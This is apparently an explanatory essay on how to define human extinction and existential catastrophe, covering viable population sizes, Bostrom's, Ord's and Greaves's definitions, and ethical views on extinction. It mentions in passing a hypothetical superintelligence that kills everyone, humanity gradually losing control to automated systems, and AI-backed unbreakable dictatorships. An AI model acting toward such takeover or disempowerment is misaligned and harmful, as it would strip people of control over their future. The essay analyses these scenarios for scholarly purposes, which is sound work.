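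Franklin chose 500 for the long term because mutation also creates new variety. He assumed that, for a typical inherited trait, mutation replaces about a thousandth of the useful variety in each generation. When *N* is 500, chance removes variety at the same rate. The geneticist Russell Lande argued in 1995 that most of those mutations are harmful and that the figure should be nearer 5,000. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues proposed doubling both of Franklin's numbers, to 100 and 1,000. The number of living individuals has to be larger than *N*, often several times larger, because some are too young or too old to breed and some have many more offspring than others.

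In a 2007 meta-analysis, the ecologist Lochran Traill and colleagues gathered published estimates of minimum viable populations for 212 species and adjusted them to a common standard. The median was 4,169 individuals. Some of the same researchers later suggested 5,000 adults as a general target for conservation. Curtis Flather and colleagues replied in 2011 that the estimates varied too much between and within species to support any single number. This objection is especially strong for humans. We breed slowly, so our population would recover slowly, but we can also store grain, build shelters and plan marriages to avoid inbreeding.

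Other researchers have studied humans directly by estimating how many people would have to board a spacecraft for their distant descendants to reach its destination. In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore calculated that about 160 would be enough for a 200-year voyage. In 2014 another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, called crews of a few hundred much too small. He recommended 40,000 for a voyage of about 150 years, to keep the travellers genetically healthy and leave a margin for disasters. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi then simulated a 6,300-year journey and found that a crew starting with 98 people could complete it safely under strict rules about who had children with whom. Torres's range runs roughly from Moore's figure to Smith's.

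These crews would be healthy volunteers of suitable ages with a working ship, whereas the survivors of a catastrophe might be old, ill and scattered. Forty thousand people spread evenly across 400 isolated valleys would be 400 populations of 100, each of which could die out separately. But survivors on Earth would have air, soil and the contents of abandoned towns, and small groups sometimes recover. In 1790, 27 people settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific, including nine mutineers from the ship *Bounty*. Ten years later, violence and illness had left only one of the men alive, along with several women and many children. By 1856 the island had nearly 200 people.

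**The ancient bottleneck.** In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues concluded in *Science* that about 930,000 years ago the number of our ancestors who were breeding fell to about 1,280 and stayed there for about 117,000 years. They inferred this from how many genetic variants were rare and how many were common in the genomes of 3,154 living people.

If this is right, a population well below most of the long-term thresholds lasted for thousands of generations. Other scientists doubt it. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the anthropologist Chris Stringer pointed out that humans were living in many places during the supposed bottleneck. Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula judged the genetic evidence insufficient, and Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that the bottleneck was probably an artefact of the statistical method. According to *Extinction of the human species*, newer evidence also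 makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba volcano 74,000 years ago nearly wiped humans out, as scientists once thought.

Even a confirmed bottleneck would be weak evidence of what usually happens to small populations, because only the ones that recovered have living descendants whose genomes we can read. Many other human groups of the same size may have died out.

Extinction should still be defined as a population of zero, not as any of these figures. These figures are estimates of whether a population will last, and a population of 100 that is likely to die out is not yet extinct. Someone mainly worried about humanity's future can make separate forecasts for a fall below 5,000 people and for the death of the last person.

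### What "forever" adds and what it costs

If the definition left out "forever", the century between the plague and the thawed embryos would count as human extinction, and most people would find it odd to say that humans had gone extinct and were now doing well. Something like this has already happened to the bucardo, a Spanish mountain goat. The last one died in January 2000. In 2003 scientists cloned it from frozen cells, and the clone was born alive but died within minutes. The bucardo therefore became demographically extinct twice, and only the second extinction could be terminal, because the clone's birth ended the first.

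Whether a species can return after extinction depends on what a species is. If *Homo sapiens* is a class, like gold, machines could bring it back by building people from a stored DNA sequence. Ghiselin and Hull argued that a species is instead an individual. On that view, people built after every human cell had perished would not be *Homo sapiens*, just as a replica of a demolished church is not the old church. People grown from thawed embryos are easier to accept as *Homo sapiens* because they continue the line of descent. Someone who counts frozen embryos as members of the species would say that the population had never reached zero.

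If extinction means that humans are gone forever, nobody can confirm it by observation. Even if a machine searched the whole Earth and found that no humans had lived for 10,000 years, the claim that none would ever live again would still be a prediction. *Not all extinctions are equal* leaves permanence out of its definition and lists reversibility as one of the features that can vary between extinctions. This makes extinction easier to confirm, but it also counts a temporary disappearance as extinction, which is not what most people mean by "human extinction".

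A practical compromise is to ask whether anything remains from which humans could return. If there were no living people, stored embryos or usable cells, and nobody able to build a human from a recorded genome, an observer could reasonably call the extinction permanent. This resembles the IUCN rule, which also requires that there be no reasonable doubt, rather than certainty. The observer could be mistaken, for example if frozen embryos remained undiscovered under the Antarctic ice, but someone could at least look for the things the claim depends on.

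### What "premature" adds and what it costs

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "premature extinction", because a definition that covered every extinction would make existential catastrophe certain. But calling an extinction premature requires a baseline for what counts as too early. Public health statisticians choose an arbitrary baseline for deaths. In the United States, they often count a death before the age of 75 as premature.

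Humanity has no comparable life table, but there are several possible baselines. One is the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so by this standard extinction would be premature for roughly another 700,000 years. Another baseline is how long the Earth can support us. *Extinction of the human species* says that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, but that humans may have adapted or moved elsewhere by then.

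A third baseline is the completion of some task. Mantella discusses what Torres calls the argument from unfinished business, which holds that extinction would be bad because it would cut short a project shared by many generations, such as building a just civilisation. Torres admits that it would be a pity to die out before science had produced a complete picture of reality, but regards this as a preference, not a moral claim.

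Suppose our species dies out two million years from now, long after completing its science. Its extinction would be late by the mammal and scientific baselines but early by the solar baseline. The mammal and solar baselines are based on natural facts, but no fact determines which baseline to use. A species' lifespan also doesn't determine whether it missed anything or wasted its time.

The disagreement hardly matters for claims about this century. Extinction by 2100 would be premature by all three standards, so the speaker can leave out "premature" and give the date. The disagreement does matter when someone adds up risks over millions of years or says that humanity should last as long as possible.

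### What a strict definition makes someone prove

Anyone who says that a disaster could cause human extinction, in the strict sense, has to explain how it would reach the last survivors. According to Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, *Extinction of the human species*, the disaster would have to kill nearly everyone across all the environments where people live, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome our ability to understand and respond to it. A population in this state would be doomed, but the last death might come decades later. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", including for several threats combined.

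A nuclear war could kill most people and still fall far short of extinction. The review cites an estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, chiefly because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other modellers expect less smoke and a milder outcome. Even if the higher estimate is right, about three billion people would remain, as many as were alive in 1960. To bring the population below 40,000, the war would have to kill all but one person in every 200,000. Some parts of the southern hemisphere would probably cool by only two or three degrees, and people there could still fish and grow some crops. The review concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

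The same obstacle applies to disease. The review cites an estimate that epidemics from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, but descendants of the survivors still live there. To cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing how one could do this.

Distance and variety protect people from disasters that do not target them. They would help less against an AI that hunted survivors or changed the whole planet's environment regardless of whether humans could live in it. Torres describes a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week by means we cannot understand. The scenario meets the strict definition because Torres stipulates that everybody dies. Torres uses it to ask why this would be bad, and is sceptical that it will happen. Anyone who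 offers such a scenario as a forecast still has to give reasons to think a machine could and would do it.

The strict definition can also make dangers look too small. Evidence that a war would leave survivors does not show that the species would recover. In *Extinction Is Forever*, a chapter in a conservation textbook, Wilson and Primack (2019) note that extinctions seldom have a single cause, and the same may be true of ours. Suppose a nuclear war in 2050 kills five billion people and destroys the factories that make vaccines, and plagues and famines then kill the rest by 2300. The war would not have caused extinction directly, but without it the species might have survived. Anyone who makes a claim about whether nuclear war could end the human race should say whether this sequence would count as extinction by nuclear war.

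## Defining existential catastrophe when people survive

A nuclear war that kills five billion people and leaves three billion alive does not make humans extinct. But suppose the survivors' descendants live on the edge of hunger for the next million years and never again build a hospital or a telescope. Many writers on existential risk think this would be nearly as bad as extinction, and they want a term that covers both.

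Greaves gives three examples of such futures. War or disease could shrink the population and leave people at subsistence level for good. A totalitarian government could use advanced technology to keep control of the whole world, so that most future people have poor lives. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. She points out that people who do not think early extinction would be very bad may still dread such a government, so the wider term is useful to them too.

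An existential catastrophe can also happen long before extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime whose surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe was the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst damage came with the takeover, because after that something was bound to kill everyone eventually. They still advise people who mean extinction to say "extinction risk", which needs no explaining.

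### The definitions in use

Four published definitions include disasters that people survive.

- In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".
- Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed this to a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".
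- In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".
- In 2020, Ord defined it in *The Precipice* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a wording that Convergence Analysis sets beside the others.

Bostrom's 2013 paper also replaced his bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new classes. All four refer to "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation has close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. In the first, humanity goes extinct before reaching maturity. In the second, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In the third, it reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, for example if machines without consciousness replace us and build a rich civilisation that nobody experiences. In the fourth,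 it reaches maturity without such flaws but later ruins its prospects.

Permanent stagnation includes some futures that sound pleasant. If people lived happily on Earth until the Sun died, with technology a little better than ours, Bostrom's scheme would count this as an existential catastrophe. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that people living in such a future might not recognise any catastrophe. Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, answers by comparing this future to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once, but may lose most of what life could have offered. The comparison will persuade only those who already think a larger and more advanced future would be much better than a happy one on Earth.

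Ord explains that his short definition includes cases where a little flourishing is still possible, or where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, although its wording might seem to require that nothing remains of humanity's potential. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis would rather add "the vast majority of" to the definition, since many readers will see it without Ord's explanation.

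### Torres's complaint about Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks in a grid, with an example in each box.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Car theft | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a larger version, with a "transgenerational" row above "global" and an "imperceptible" column before "endurable". In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) calls this version "tautological, inconsistent, and empirically inadequate".

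Part of the complaint is that people can survive some "terminal" events, though Torres had already conceded that Bostrom's special sense of the word removes the contradiction. Bostrom counts severe brain damage and life imprisonment as terminal for an individual. Still, the word was a poor choice because it can be confused with "fatal". *Endgame Philosophy* describes global endurable risks as those that would cause mass suffering without extinction, which would make an everlasting tyranny endurable. For Bostrom, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable because humanity could recover, but an everlasting one would not. By 2013 he had replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which avoids this confusion.

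Torres argues that the definition of an existential risk is tautological because it requires permanence twice. A transgenerational event affects everyone alive and every later generation, so it is already permanent. A terminal event causes death or a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life, and Torres considers the word "permanent" here redundant.

Even if this were right, it would make the definition wordy, not circular. But the two requirements seem different. One concerns how long the harm lasts in a person's life, and the other how many generations suffer it. If a poison blinded everyone now alive but children born later could see, the harm would be permanent for each victim but would not reach later generations. If every child from now on had a terrible illness at age six and then recovered fully, the harm would reach every generation but would not be permanent for anyone. Bostrom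 needs both requirements to exclude both cases.

Torres is right that the grid's rows mix two measures. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people an event affects at one time, while "transgenerational" describes how long its effects last. A harmful but survivable mutation may be passed down for thousands of years, affecting few people at any one time but many in total, and the grid has no box for it. Torres proposes measuring spread in space and spread in time separately. This also solves a problem with ageing, which kills everyone but does not end the species. Read literally, the 2002 grid classes ageing as global and terminal, and therefore as an existential risk. Torres suspects that Bostrom added the extra row to avoid this result.

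So the grid misplaces some lesser risks, but its faults do not affect Bostrom's written definition, which does not mention rows or columns. Torres keeps Bostrom's general idea. Torres had earlier suggested reserving "existential risk" for extinction, but *A New Typology of Risks* argues for including the worst permanent tyrannies, because humanity could neither recover nor learn from them.

### Counting the value that an event in fact destroys

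Greaves tests a series of definitions of existential catastrophe against awkward cases. The narrowest that she takes seriously is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This definition excludes every disaster that people survive, and it may also include events that are not catastrophes. If a machine without feelings replaced us and then created vast numbers of happy beings of some other kind, she thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

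She next defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much worse things would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This measure includes our effects on other animals but excludes pleasures that distant aliens will have anyway.

This is an ex post definition, so it depends on what actually happens afterwards. If a dictator took over the world with the help of AI and seemed certain to rule forever, people living under him could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because his regime might still collapse. Greaves does not consider this a serious defect. People can still try to reduce the chance of such a takeover and call that reducing existential risk.

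A bigger problem is that the definition can count a small kindness as an existential catastrophe. You might help somebody across the road and delay a few people by a few seconds. They then meet different people and have different children, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have existed becomes a permanent world dictator. Your kindness meets the definition because it brought about the loss of most of the future's value.

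Greaves finds this result a little strange but perhaps correct. Nobody would have had a reason to stop you, because for all anyone knew, leaving the person at the kerb was just as likely to produce a dictator. One way to avoid the result is to count only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were, and not later effects such as the dictatorship. But this rule would also exclude extinction and permanent tyranny, because most of the loss lies in the long future that follows them. Another way is to require that the loss be predictable, but Greaves thinks that if we do that, we may as well define the catastrophe by expected value.

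### Counting expected value

A definition in terms of expected value is ex ante, meaning it depends on what people could expect beforehand. On Greaves's version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value "of the future of humanity". Helping someone across the road no longer counts as one, because no one had evidence that it would do more harm than good.

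She added the words "of the future of humanity" to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording. Without them, the fraction of expected value lost would depend on what exists elsewhere. If the universe contained a thousand other civilisations as valuable as ours, our extinction would remove only about a thousandth of all expected value, and the definition would not count it as an existential catastrophe.

Her inequality makes the definition exact. Let *V* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*(*C*) its expected value supposing that the event *C* happens, and *V*(*X*) its expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

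*V* − *V*(*C*) > α × (*V* − *V*(*X*))

The left side is the loss from *C*. The bracket on the right is the loss from painless extinction, and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose *V* is 100, and extinction would leave 20 because other animals would go on living. Humanity's future then accounts for the other 80. To qualify as an existential catastrophe, an event has to reduce *V* by more than 72 if α is 90%, or by more than 40 if α is 50%. A disaster that reduced *V* to 50 would therefore qualify if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

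The inequality gives absurd results for anyone who expects humanity's future to be worse than nothing. Suppose *V* is −50, *V*(*X*) is 0 and α is 90%. The right side is then −45. A sneeze that changes nothing loses 0 value, which is more than −45, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says she is assuming that early extinction would be enormously bad, and that people who reject this need a different benchmark.

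### Secret Lock-in

The inequality requires supposing that *C* happens, and there are two ways to do this. Greaves prefers to use evidential probabilities, the ones that a person's evidence supports. She cannot simply ask whether *C* would change the person's probabilities over time, because extinction would leave nobody with any evidence and so would not count as an existential catastrophe. She has to recalculate the probabilities on the supposition that *C* has happened, whether or not anyone would notice.

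Greaves compares the two ways in a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes most lives grim. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win, but AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Then the public finds out. She thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only informed people about it.

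To see how the methods differ, suppose that before the discovery, the regime has a 20% chance of being unbreakable, given the public's evidence. The future is worth 2 if the regime is unbreakable and 100 if it is not, and extinction would be worth 0. The expected value of the future is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 100, or 80.4.

Conditioning on the discovery means discarding every possibility in which people don't make the discovery, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100%. People would rarely find convincing proof that the regime was unbreakable if it could be broken, so it is unbreakable in nearly all the remaining possibilities. The expected value falls to about 2, a loss of more than 97%, so by this method the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe.

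Imaging means working out what would have followed in each original possibility if the discovery had happened there. If the regime was unbreakable, people would have learned the truth. If it was fragile, they would have found misleading proof, perhaps a forged document, and the regime would have stayed fragile. Finding proof does not make the regime unbreakable, so the chance that it is unbreakable remains 20%, the expected value remains 80.4, and the discovery is not a catastrophe by this method.

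A barometer works in a similar way. When the needle falls, we should expect a storm, but pushing it down with a finger would not cause one. Conditioning uses the event as evidence, while imaging considers only its effects. Decision theorists use imaging for the same purpose in Newcomb's problem, where a choice is evidence of a reward but doesn't cause it.

Greaves prefers imaging, though she does not think the other answer would lead anyone to waste money. A government that banned all investigation of the regime to prevent the bad news would also prevent people from learning that the regime was fragile.

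Even with imaging, the result depends on how we describe the takeover. Suppose the expected value was 100 before it. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", and the evidence gives a 20% chance that it will be unbreakable, the expected value falls only to 80.4, which is not an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds. If the event is "an unbreakable dictatorship takes over", the expected value falls to 2. Both descriptions are true of what happened, but the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only if the description includes the secret fact that the dictatorship is unbreakable.

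Past disasters raise another difficulty. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everybody has known about it since, the probability in 2023 that it happened is 100%. Supposing that it happened changes nothing, so it seems not to be an existential catastrophe in 2023. Greaves replies that we should ask whether it was one when it occurred, using the evidence from before then. This fits ordinary speech, since we judge how bad the outbreak of a war was by comparing it with the peace that people could have expected.

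Greaves also considers using objective chances, which do not depend on anyone's evidence. An existential catastrophe would then happen between two dates if the expected value calculated from those chances fell far enough between them. This works well for Secret Lock-in, because the chance of overthrowing the regime collapsed at the takeover. It fails if the chances come from fundamental physics and physics is deterministic, because the actual future would always have had a chance of 100%, and no event could change that. The chances would have to come from a more everyday description of the world, such as the one John F. Kennedy used when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But there are many such descriptions, from biology to political science, and it is unclear which to choose, so Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities.

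### What "potential" could mean

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, and Greaves asks what potential is. The most natural answer is the value of the best future that is still possible. One difficulty is that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Someone who skips a party may miss meeting the love of their life there, but the two might still meet on a train. Even after human extinction, physics allows an extremely unlikely fluctuation of matter that would bring everyone back. On this definition, potential may therefore never fall.

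Her other objection comes from a case she calls Dictatorship with Narrow Escape Hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover. Afterwards it is still worth 100 if people escape, and it is worth 2 if they do not. The expected value is now

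0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98

The takeover has destroyed 97% of the expected value, but the best possible future is still worth 100. If potential is the value of the best possible future, the takeover has not reduced it, and no existential catastrophe has happened.

Hardly anyone who worries about existential risk would accept that. So when they speak of lost potential, they must mean that good futures have become impossible or very unlikely.

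Greaves argues that limiting the first meaning to realistic possibilities would still bring in probabilities, because whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability. A cut-off would also make potential change abruptly. If we ignored every future with a chance below 5%, humanity's potential would be 2 under a regime with a 4% chance of falling and 100 under one with a 6% chance. The expected values are 5.92 and 7.88, which better reflect how similar the two situations are.

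Ord also mentions defining potential as the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. Greaves rejects this definition because many of the feared futures are bad precisely because people will not act well. Suppose the dictatorship would have a 90% chance of falling if everyone under it, including the guards, behaved perfectly. Potential in this sense would be 90.2 after the takeover, a fall of less than 10%. But the guards will not behave perfectly, so that figure understates how much the takeover has damaged people's actual prospects.

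Greaves concludes that "potential" is best read as just expected value, and that saying so would be less confusing. Ord deliberately does not say how the possible futures determine our potential. This lets people with different theories use his definition, but they may disagree about whether a given takeover meets it.

The following table applies four definitions to four of the cases. It assumes that Greaves's fraction is 90% and that the regime in Secret Lock-in began well before the discovery.

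| Event | Value lost in fact | Expected value lost, by conditioning | Expected value lost, by imaging | Best possible future lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover with a 1% chance of escape, and nobody escapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same takeover, but people escape after ten years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helping someone across the road, which leads to tyranny | Yes | No | No | No |
| Discovering that a regime is unbreakable | No | Yes | No | No |

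### Whether the loss has to be permanent

In the table's second row, people lose ten years and then recover. Bostrom requires the destruction of potential to be permanent, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord used a similar regime to show a problem with this requirement. If a takeover that leaves a slight chance of escape doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes something we have the same reasons to avoid. But if it does count and people then escape, the loss was not permanent.

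Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition avoids the problem because expected value can fall and later rise. Under it, the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the escape was what they call an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They suggest that the origin of life may have been one. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of many fairy tales.

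They also say that if the hope of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, because it lost most of its expected value at the takeover and most of the remainder when that hope disappeared. The second loss is that large only if life under the regime is bad enough. With the figures above, losing the hope of escape reduces expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third. If the future under the regime were worth 0.1 instead of 2, expected value would fall from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 91%, and they would be right.

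Greaves nevertheless puts "permanent" back into her preferred definition because of a hypothetical case. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than the total number we expect to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The expected value lost could be as great as in extinction, but the disaster is over within two centuries. She grants that the case is unrealistic. The dangers that worry people would make the whole future worse, and requiring permanence keeps attention on those.

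Adding the word "permanent" need not exclude a catastrophe that people later escape, if the word describes the loss they could expect at the time. After the takeover with a 1% chance of escape, the outlook is far worse for every later century, so the takeover counts even if people do escape. After the sadist's crime, the outlook for the centuries beyond 2200 is as good as it ever was, so the crime does not count. Excluding the crime implies nothing about how bad it would be, and someone whose main concern is suffering would have good reason to include it.

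### Three separate endpoints

Another approach is to name the outcomes separately instead of using a single measure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes.

- Biological extinction has happened when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse has happened when humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. The rebuilt civilisation would not have to resemble ours.
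- Permanent disempowerment has happened when humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with every realistic way of getting it back. People might still be numerous, healthy and rich.

People could become disempowered without a disaster happening first. They might hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems decide better or faster. Each step could be reasonable, but together the steps might weaken the institutions people would need to reverse them. People who delegate a great deal are not disempowered if they can still take the decisions back.

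Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. A probability describes how uncertain we are about whether an outcome will happen, which is different from the outcome happening. A doctor may reasonably give a patient in a coma a 1% chance of waking. If the patient wakes a year later, the coma was never permanent, though the doctor's estimate may still have been a good one. A long wait doesn't prove permanence either, since a civilisation in ruins might still recover.

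Evidence that a catastrophe is permanent has to include a reason why people could not recover later. Bostrom asks for such a reason because he thinks people would probably rebuild even after a total collapse. He suggests that the disaster might destroy a resource needed for rebuilding, or that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly. Or somebody might discover an easy way for tiny groups to bring down a civilisation, and nobody could erase that knowledge. He is more doubtful about an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. The cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, and later civilisations would have to keep failing to learn from earlier ones.

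Under Greaves's expected-value definition, the takeover in the narrow escape hatch case is already an existential catastrophe, whereas under Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint scheme it is a disaster with a 99% chance of turning out to be permanent. The endpoint wording seems better for forecasts. If "existential catastrophe" means a large fall in expected value, then a 10% risk of one is a 10% chance that other probabilities will change, and historians might never agree on whether they did. The expected-value wording is better for people deciding whether to resist a takeover, because they have to act before anyone can know whether it will last.

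The three endpoints leave gaps. A human dictator who ruled the world for ever would not cause extinction and might not cause collapse. It is unclear whether humanity would be disempowered, because one human would have all the influence he wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their definition does not settle how influence must be shared among people. Since permanent tyranny is the standard example in this literature, anyone using the scheme should add a rule about it. The endpoints also leave out a future in which people remain free and capable but fill the galaxy with suffering animals. Bostrom could call that a flawed realisation of humanity's potential.

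Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. If uploads or other successors could carry on those prospects, they say, an assessor would have to define what makes a successor a continuation of humanity and revise the classification to match. The death of the last *Homo sapiens* would then still be extinction, but not always an existential catastrophe. The assessor should then also say whether successors can keep a civilisation going under the second endpoint, and whether their influence counts as ours under the third.

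### Whether every setback becomes an extinction risk

Arepo objects to any definition that lets "unrecoverable" mean "unlikely to recover". Arepo argues that a civilisation that can never recover from a collapse will stay on Earth and die out much sooner than if it had spread to other stars, and that most of what it loses is the time after that early extinction. An unrecoverable collapse is therefore mainly a way of going extinct prematurely. But if a collapse counts because it makes recovery less likely, then every setback does some of the same harm. Arepo accepts this conclusion and proposes a model in which even the 2008 financial crisis slightly raised the risk of premature extinction.

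Arepo adds that we cannot say where unrecoverable states begin. On some assumptions, the danger of extinction is already so high that humanity has little chance of reaching other stars. In that case, we might already be in an unrecoverable state, even though nothing in particular has gone wrong.

The best reply is to distinguish a risk from a catastrophe, which writers in this field often fail to do. Convergence Analysis quotes a paper on pandemics that gives each one "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk", where "risk" presumably means "catastrophe". Almost any setback may carry some existential risk, but it is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. If the financial crisis raised the chance of early extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it reduced the expected value of humanity's future by roughly a ten-thousandth,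 far less than 50% or 90%.

The worry that we may already be in an unrecoverable state has a similar answer. Greaves's inequality measures how far an event lowers expected value, not how low expected value already is. If humanity's chances have always been poor, that is bad, but it is not a catastrophe by this definition.

Arepo is right that the threshold does not help anyone set priorities. A charity choosing between preventing a likely setback that would destroy 5% of expected value and an unlikely one that would destroy 95% should multiply each loss by its probability, whether or not either loss counts as an "existential catastrophe".

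The threshold also misses slow declines. If seventy setbacks each destroyed 5% of the remaining expected value, about 97% of it would be gone, but no single setback would count as an existential catastrophe. We can count the decline only by treating the whole series as one event, and then it is hard to say when that event happened. Ord faces the same timing problem with climate change, whose worst effects might come centuries after the emissions that caused them. He dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return, so he could count it as happening this century even if most of the damage came much later.

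## Stating the value system behind the definition

Dating Ord's point of no return requires a value judgment, because someone has to decide that the futures still possible afterward are much worse than those possible before. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Writers on extinction often leave their axiology unstated, and Finneron-Burns remarks that many philosophers assume extinction is bad and go straight to asking how to avoid it.

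Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to "premature" extinction and to "potential" for "desirable" development. Suppose that in 2200 people take up peaceful farming and live contentedly for a million years, until a supervolcano kills them. Readers who think desirable development means science and the settlement of other planets will say that humanity lost most of its potential in 2200, while those who think it means contentment will say that nothing went wrong before the eruption. The second group may not even call the extinction premature, since a million years is a typical span for a mammal species.

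Readers disagree about "flourishing" in the same way. Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science and sport, and may doubt that the contented farmers are flourishing. Mogensen adds that perfectionists have some reason to average achievements rather than add them up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. By that reasoning, a million years of mediocre contentment could make human history worse as a whole.

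A definition can also express values without using any value words. A threshold such as the death of a tenth of the world's population leaves out the misery of the survivors, the animals that die and the children the dead would have had. Whoever chose it decided that human deaths were the loss to count, or at least the easiest to measure.

Values even affect who counts as human. Mogensen observes that people who want to conserve valuable things that already exist will naturally require future humans to resemble us in body and mind. Those who care about which values govern the future can accept descendants very unlike us, as long as they changed for good reasons.

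### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference is like the one between dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death but not mind no longer existing, or may fear both.

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or cut their lives short. Torres sorts ethical views by what they add to this point of agreement.

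- Equivalence views add nothing. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last people died of old age about 120 years later, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the result.
- On further-loss views, being extinct is bad too, because of what would be missing afterwards. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
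- Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them still condemn killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts a "dying-extinction" through childlessness but rejects a "killing-extinction".

If a plague spread until it had killed everyone, people in all three camps would generally agree that things got worse as the deaths mounted. After the last death, an equivalence theorist would think that things get no worse, a further-loss theorist that they have suddenly become much worse, and a pro-extinctionist that they have started to improve.

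Torres leans towards an equivalence view but still wants to prevent extinction, since any likely cause would kill billions of people. Torres also thinks that dying out could bring a special kind of despair, because people couldn't comfort one another, as they do in ordinary disasters, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Equivalence and further-loss theorists can therefore support many of the same policies. They are more likely to disagree when they have to choose between preventing a fairly likely disaster that would kill half of humanity and a very unlikely one that would kill everyone.

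### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

In a population of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and the total war kills 80 million more. But those 80 million might have rebuilt civilisation, and killing them prevents the lives of all their descendants. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years if the population stayed constant and people lived a century on average. That is more than 60,000 times the number alive today.

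Parfit's answer depends on the survivors' prospects. If they had only a one in ten chance of recovering, the 99% war would destroy about 90% of the expected value of the future. Even someone who shared Parfit's values would then agree with most people that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

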